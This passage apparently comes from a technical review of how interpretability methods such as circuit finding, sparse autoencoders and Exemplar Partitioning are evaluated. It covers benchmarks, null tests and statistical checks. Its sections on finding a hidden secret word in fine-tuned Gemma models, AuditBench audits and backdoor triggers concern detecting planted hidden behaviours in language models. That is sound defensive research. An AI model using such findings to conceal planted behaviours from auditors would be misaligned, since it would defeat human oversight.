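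Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to reconstruct a compiled network's program from its weights. The model reproduced the original program exactly for more than 30% of the test networks, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. Nobody can do anything similar for a natural language model, so a method may succeed on compiled networks only because the test is easy.

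Roughly 40% of the recovered programs gave the right answers with different code, so matching a network's behaviour is not enough to establish which steps the network uses.

### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to keep the known circuit while making the network more realistic. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Training works as follows:

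1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the new transformer, and leave some components unassigned.
2. Run the program and the transformer on one input, but replace the value of one step, in both, with its value from another input. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.
3. Replace the activation of an unassigned component in the same way, and penalise any change in the output.
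4. Penalise wrong answers in ordinary runs.

They added the third step to an earlier method. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component computes this correctly, while two unassigned components add 2x and −2x. These cancel, so the output is always right, and the second step doesn't reveal the problem because it leaves the unassigned components unchanged. Replacing only the first unassigned component's value with its value for another input, y, changes the output by 2(y − x), which the third step penalises.

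Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it passed both replacement tests on every validation example. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Replacing components outside the circuit with their average values had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

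On the 16 main networks, ACDC found the true connections significantly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network it can mask. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, did not show which method was better. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, did poorly in its basic form but about as well as ACDC when it used integrated gradients.

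However, the networks' gradients were unusually small, possibly because training required perfect scores. The basic gradient method's poor result may therefore not hold for natural networks. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models.

Each InterpBench network performs a single small task, so it has too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses InterpBench's 86 RASP programs, along with another set of 121. It also describes an alternative approach that restricts training to weights that can be translated back into a valid RASP program.

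### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on four ordinary language models and on one network trained, in the style of InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for identifying indirect objects. On that network, it scores each method by AUROC, with the circuit's true connections as the positive examples.

For the natural models, the benchmark can measure only the faithfulness of a circuit C to the whole network N:

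f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A perfect match gives f = 1. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so 0 is the best result. The table compares the two scores on the indirect object task.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
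|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching every connection separately gave the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 small, but in a second network, whose circuit is known, it ranked the true connections worse than a random ordering did. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. Using average activations ranked the known connections well but gave much less faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a method has found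 the true connections, though the faithfulness and ranking results come from different networks.

The benchmark's organisers later invited other teams to compete. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit-finding methods. The strongest either combined the scores of several existing methods or discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. They matched or improved on earlier results for natural models, but none has a score for the known circuit. One method had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task, so good results on one model may not carry over to another.

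A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. A network given 17 + 25 should answer 42. The experimenter replaces the values of the units thought to hold the carried 1 with the values those units take when the network is given 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If those units do hold the carried 1, the answer should become 32. The score is the percentage of such replacements that produce the expected answer.

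| Units | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with labelled examples | 54% | 31% |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 47% | 33% |
| Selected SAE latents | 38% | 32% |

These scores are averages over layers. Across the benchmark's tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than the activation's own coordinates. The low scores for addition are hard to interpret because the researchers are guessing that the network adds by carrying a 1. If a network adds in some other way, as the separate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest it may, even a perfect method would score badly.

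High scores can also be misleading. In the 2025 competition, one team used nonlinear functions to help train directions and raised Llama's average score for locating a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find almost any variable, including ones the network doesn't contain.

### Board games

When a network is trained on the moves of a board game, the state of the game is known exactly. In Othello, the moves so far determine what is on each of the 64 squares. A tester can therefore find the latent that best detects a disc on a given square and calculate its F1 score, or check how much of the board a set of latents can reconstruct.

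A strict partition is harder to test this way. Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, which gives more than 10³⁰ conceivable boards, so no readable partition could have a region for each board. The tester can only check whether the partition's regions separate particular properties, such as whether a corner is occupied.

The rules determine the state of the game but not how a network stores it. The Othello probes described earlier worked far better with the labels "mine" and "yours" than with black and white. Suppose a latent is active exactly when a particular square holds a stone of the player to move. If black and white are equally likely to hold the square and to be next to move, half of the latent's activations will be on black stones, and it will miss half of the black stones. Although the latent perfectly detects something the network represents, its F1 as a detector of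 black stones is only 0.5.

The same problem affects tasks other than games. The networks trained to track rearranged objects all produced the right order but computed different intermediate states. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the tester chose the wrong labels. Board games also have a small, fixed set of rules, so a method that recovers a game's state may still struggle with the open-ended content of ordinary text.

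### Finding a hidden word

Planting a secret in a model makes the test more like an audit of a real language model. Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it. Other researchers had trained each version to give clues about one secret word, such as "gold" or "book", without using the word.

For each version, she built a partition from 500 transcripts of the clue-giving game, using activations at layer 32. She took these only from the two fixed tokens that open each of the model's turns, so the secret word was never the token being processed. She then ran the original model, which had not learned the secret, on the same transcripts. Any region that contained activations from the altered model but none from the original became a candidate. To interpret each candidate, she listed the vocabulary tokens most similar to the region's average direction.

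In 17 of the 21 models, at least one candidate had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of them the word ranked first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these two models as successes brings the total to 19. No region revealed "rock" or "salt", even at six other layers.

Rumbelow selected the candidates without using the secret word, but she knew it when she chose which candidate to report and when she judged whether its tokens were related. This probably mattered little for the 17 exact matches, because the word was unlikely to appear by chance. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so if the tokens were random, even 121 regions, the most in any partition, would have about a 0.2% chance of including a given word among the top four tokens of any region. Her judgement matters more for "book" and "song",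 because a person who knows the answer can see connections that others would miss.

An auditor would also have to decide which candidate to believe. Rumbelow tried a fixed rule that considered only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the altered model. One of them revealed the word in 13 of the 21 cases. In a separate test, she gave a language model the top region's tokens and asked it to guess the secret word. The tokens improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair", where the tokens were words like "Sure" and "OK", and for "flag", where the model often guessed "banner".

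The choice of layer also matters. The secret word "gold" was the top token at layers 32 and 36, but it ranked below 8,000th at layers 20 and 24 and below 89,000th at layer 40. An auditor who didn't know the word would have no direct way to tell which layer to trust.

The test also depends on comparison with the original model and on transcripts in which the secret is always relevant. A natural fault may have been present from the start of training and may affect only a few unusual prompts.

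### Planted behaviours

The 2026 audits in AuditBench are stricter in one respect, because the investigating agent has to identify the hidden behaviour without being told what it is. SAEs gave little help in those audits, whereas Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning usually found the secret word. These results don't establish that one method is better. A single word is easy to spot in a list of tokens, but a habit such as flattery may have no characteristic word. Exemplar Partitioning also had the unaltered model to compare against.

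Backdoors give researchers a more precise known answer, the trigger itself, but knowing the trigger doesn't show which internal units are correct. Similarly, when OpenAI trained models on bad advice, its researchers knew what had caused the misalignment but still had to search for the latents that controlled it. A behaviour planted by a short period of extra training may also leave a more concentrated trace than one that developed gradually over training, so a method that reliably finds planted behaviours could still miss natural ones.

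### Injected faults

The most direct test of a debugging tool would be to damage a chosen neuron and check whether the tool ranks it first. Neither DeepFault nor its path-based successor planted a fault in its published tests, so their results do not confirm that either method finds the neuron responsible for a failure.

A suspicion score could fail such a test on the program that calculates the fraction of "x"s. Suppose someone damages the MLP so that the neuron that marks "x" also marks "y". The program then gives a wrong answer for every sequence that contains a "y". Suppose also that the test has 100 failing sequences and 100 passing ones, and that 90 of the passing ones contain an "x". The damaged neuron is active in all 100 failures and in those 90 passing sequences, so its Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of a neuron that is always active. A healthy neuron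 that detects "y", the input that triggers the failure, would score 1.0 and rank above the damaged one.

A compiled or InterpBench-style network would suit this kind of test because its builders know what each component should do. However, the result would apply only to faults confined to one component. Mislabelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate can affect every weight, and in those cases there is no single faulty neuron to find.

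Hu and colleagues' case study of the ResNet18 image classifier comes closest to such a test, because they damaged known parts of the network. But their method only had to choose between the encoder and the final layer, and it was usually wrong when they damaged a single block. A small fault in a natural network is more like damage to a single block, and a neuron-level tool would have to choose among thousands of units instead of two.

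## Testing partitions when no answer is known

Researchers don't know the correct partition for natural language models, so they test partitions indirectly. They check whether the units can rebuild the activations, whether a language model can describe the units, whether the units match labelled concepts, and whether editing the units changes the studied network's answers. A partition can score well on all of these tests even if its units aren't the ones the network uses.

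### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests into one suite and uses it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Four of the tests measure reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The other four measure feature absorption, how well an SAE helps remove chosen knowledge from a model, and the effects of two kinds of ablation.

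SAEs ranked differently on different tests. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the tests into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide these trade-offs.

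### Reconstruction

SAEBench replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. If H is the model's average loss, then:

loss recovered = (H with zeros − H with reconstructions) / (H with zeros − H originally)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the reconstructions and 10.0 with zeros. The score is then (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 0.95. This looks nearly perfect even though the reconstructions raise the loss by a fifth, because setting the whole layer to zero raises it far more.

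A high score is evidence that the latents together preserve most of the information the model uses from that layer. It is weak evidence about any single latent, because SAEs can reconstruct synthetic activations well while missing most of the true features.

A partition that scores low on this test may still be useful. Rumbelow adapted Exemplar Partitioning to the test by rebuilding each activation from the direction of its nearest region. With 203 regions, the reconstructions explained only about half the variance in the activations. Those regions would be a poor replacement for the activations, but they might still help flag problems.

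### Automated interpretability scores

Korznikov and colleagues scored the descriptions of 200 latents per SAE. For each latent, they used 50 passages that activated it and 50 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

A high score means the description predicts when the latent is active. It doesn't show that the network uses the latent, or that adding its decoder direction would produce the described concept. Narrow latents are also easier to describe, which may be why larger dictionaries score better here even as absorption gets worse.

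Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes descriptions look more reliable than they would be in use. If a latent is active in only one passage out of 1,000, a description that correctly classifies 90% of each kind will pick out mostly inactive passages, because there are so many more of them.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts with a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language. The tester finds the latent whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Some versions use several latents.

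High accuracy shows that the dictionary contains a latent that tracks the concept on these texts, but not that the latent tracks nothing else, that the model uses it, or that the thousands of unselected latents mean anything.

An SAE's score should be compared with the score from selecting coordinates of the original activation instead of latents. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.65 this way, where guessing gives 0.5. An SAE that scores 0.72 is therefore only 0.07 better than the raw coordinates, although it is 0.22 better than guessing.

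### Causal editing

RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The tester encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", then trains a mask that selects which latent strengths to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

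The score is the average of cause, which is how often an edit changes the intended attribute, and isolation, which is how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so a score near 0.5 may mean that editing the latents has little effect.

Causal editing is closer to debugging than reconstruction, automated interpretability or sparse probing are, because it tries to change particular answers the network gives. A high score shows that some set of latents gives separate control over the chosen attributes. But training selects that set using the desired answers, and successful control doesn't prove that the network normally uses those latents to compute the answer.

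Exemplar Partitioning did badly here. With 203 regions, its cause score was at most 0.06 and its overall score at most 0.29. Trained SAEs for the same layer scored about 0.72 in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Rebuilding an activation from a single region discards too much information to allow a precise edit.

### AxBench

Exemplar Partitioning did much better at detecting concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. For each concept, a detector gets 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't, then scores new texts. Some of the new texts without the concept are deliberately hard because they use a word related to it in a different sense.

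The table gives Rumbelow's results for Exemplar Partitioning at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, along with the published scores for other methods.

| Method | How it uses the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Paired SAE latent | Not at all: the benchmark already pairs a latent with each concept | 0.755 |
| Selected SAE latent | To choose the best of about 16,000 latents | 0.911 |
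| Bag of words | To train a classifier on the words in the text | 0.931 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | To choose the best of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Fitted probe | To train a new direction | 0.946 |
| ReFT-r1 | To train a direction for both detection and steering | 0.965 |

Choosing an SAE latent by its description gives a score of 0.755. Using labels to choose a different latent from the same SAE raises the score to 0.911, the largest improvement. With labelled examples, a fitted probe does slightly better than any latent or region chosen from a ready-made dictionary.

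The bag-of-words classifier doesn't use the model's activations, yet it scores higher than the selected SAE latent and comes within 0.006 of Exemplar Partitioning. A high score is therefore evidence that a detector is useful, but not that a unit inside the network represents the concept.

Rumbelow's figure is also the best score from ten configurations, which combined five dictionary sizes with two ways of representing a region. Using each region's stored exemplar instead of its average lowered the score from 0.937 to 0.832 for the same dictionary. An engineer who had to choose a configuration in advance might get a lower score.

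The benchmark took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. It therefore leaves out any concept for which the SAE has no described latent, and can't show whether another method would find such concepts. Choosing concepts this way doesn't always favour SAEs, because a wrong description counts against the paired latent even if the latent represents something else well.

A detector could also score well on Wu and colleagues' texts partly by recognising which model wrote each one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and the model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones. The hard negatives reduce this risk because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

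In the steering tests, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the SAE result, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. That dispute is about steering and does not affect the detection scores.

### Noise in the scores

Small differences between scores may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before evaluation noise becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference, at 95% confidence.

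| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |

These thresholds don't account for randomness in training. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On one-latent probing with five datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their synthetic benchmark partly because they consider tests on real models too noisy to compare SAE designs.

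A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also ran some of the tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs whose latents matched those features better. But near-perfect probing accuracy can hide large differences in quality. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy at detecting single features, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

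The two ablation tests in SAEBench failed this audit. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data where every doctor is a man. It ablates the latents most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one class and checks that probes for the other classes still work. When the tests ablated 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect synthetic SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin, who helped to create SAEBench, recommends against using either test.

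### SAEs with frozen random parts

If a score reflects what an SAE has learned, preventing part of the SAE from learning should lower it substantially. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

- In a Frozen Decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- In a Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay at theirs, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
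- In a Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The third version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). However, no single restricted SAE achieved all three scores. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

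| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scores far below the trained SAE on editing, while the editing result comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse on probing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

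The 0.03 gap on probing is within the noise Chanin measured for single runs. The gap on interpretability is also about 0.03, which is larger than his threshold for that test, but Korznikov and colleagues measured it only once. Chanin cites the frozen baselines as complementary to his audit and does not dispute them.

One objection to the null test is that random starting directions still allow the rest of the SAE to learn. The objection is strongest for the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which only requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. A direction at that limit can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so it could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in this layer typically overlap by about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within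 the permitted range of any latent. That rules out a close match but not a partial one, which may be enough for editing. Raising the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, but that limit still allows a similarity of about 0.3.

The encoder in the Frozen Decoder SAE can still learn when each latent should be active, and probing and automated interpretability test only this. The SAE's good probing score may therefore reflect real learning by the encoder. When the encoder was frozen instead, the probing score fell to 0.638, no better than the 0.65 for coordinates of the original activation.

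The reply explains how the restricted SAEs could score well, but their scores still aren't evidence about decoder directions. An SAE with random directions can do nearly as well on probing as one with learned directions, so a good probing score is no reason to trust a direction for steering. Causal editing did distinguish learned directions from random ones when the random directions were completely fixed.

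Korznikov and colleagues also consider whether groups of latents represent concepts. With five latents per concept, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best restricted one 0.797, a wider gap than with one latent. They consider this only slightly better evidence of learning, and describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

### SAEs on untrained networks

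A second kind of null test randomises the network instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs produce features even from transformers that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

An untrained transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a different random vector, so an SAE could learn a latent for the word "bank" from the text alone. That latent would be easy to describe and would score well, but it would reveal nothing about what the network learned in training. If latents from a trained network score no higher than latents from an untrained copy, the score isn't evidence that the latents represent learned concepts.

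Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on the vision model CLIP. Some trained latents in two of the four layers had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

### Knockoffs and false discoveries

An investigator who searches thousands of latents for a link to some behaviour will find links by chance. If 30,000 latents are unrelated to a failure, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 300 of them.

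Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, an established statistical method, to test which latents are linked to a label. Each latent gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry. A classifier then takes the real latents and the copies together as input. Each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A latent with no real link to the label is equally likely to score positive or negative, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance.

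The investigator chooses an acceptable share of false discoveries, q, and selects every latent whose score is at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies:

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose ten latents have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.2, and q is 0.2.

| Threshold t | Latents at or above t | Latents at or below −t | Estimated false share |
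|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |

The method selects the six latents with scores of at least 0.3. If q were 0.1, it would select none, because even with no negative scores, the estimate can fall to 0.1 only if at least ten latents are selected.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. With q set at 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents as related to sentiment. If its assumptions hold, the share of false selections would average at most 10% over many repetitions of the experiment, but more than 13 of these 129 could still be false.

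The method's assumptions are doubtful for SAE latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents followed a bell-shaped distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are zero most of the time. He also calls the other 75% of latents noise, which is too strong. The method limits only false discoveries, so it may have missed some relevant latents. Even an irrelevant latent isn't necessarily noise, since a latent for legal language would be irrelevant to film reviews but still meaningful.

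Knockoffs also don't separate causes from correlations. The "keys" latent in the GPT-2 failure audit predicted failure on the original prompts, so it might well have passed a knockoff test. Only the ablation and the new prompts exposed the problem.

### Checks before relying on a partition

These results justify at least five checks before anyone relies on a partition:

1. **Compare it with a random version.** For an SAE, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data and reading the gap on each test separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so this adds about 36 hours. For Exemplar Partitioning, random directions could replace the exemplars. A claim about what the network has learned also needs a comparison with an untrained copy.
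2. **Compare it with simpler methods that use the same labels.** These should include the activation's own coordinates, a fitted probe and, for text, a classifier that sees only the words.
3. **Repeat the training and the evaluation with several seeds.** Differences smaller than the noise should not affect the choice of partition. If a decision depends on one unit, that unit should reappear in other runs.
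4. **Correct for the size of the search.** An investigator who has looked through thousands of units should control the false discovery rate and confirm the chosen units on new inputs that don't share an obvious quirk with the old ones.
5. **Test the partition on the job it has to do.** For debugging, ablating the chosen unit should reduce the failure, and ablating random units of similar strength should not. For monitoring, the operator needs the false-alarm rate on new normal runs. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 normal runs without a single alarm.
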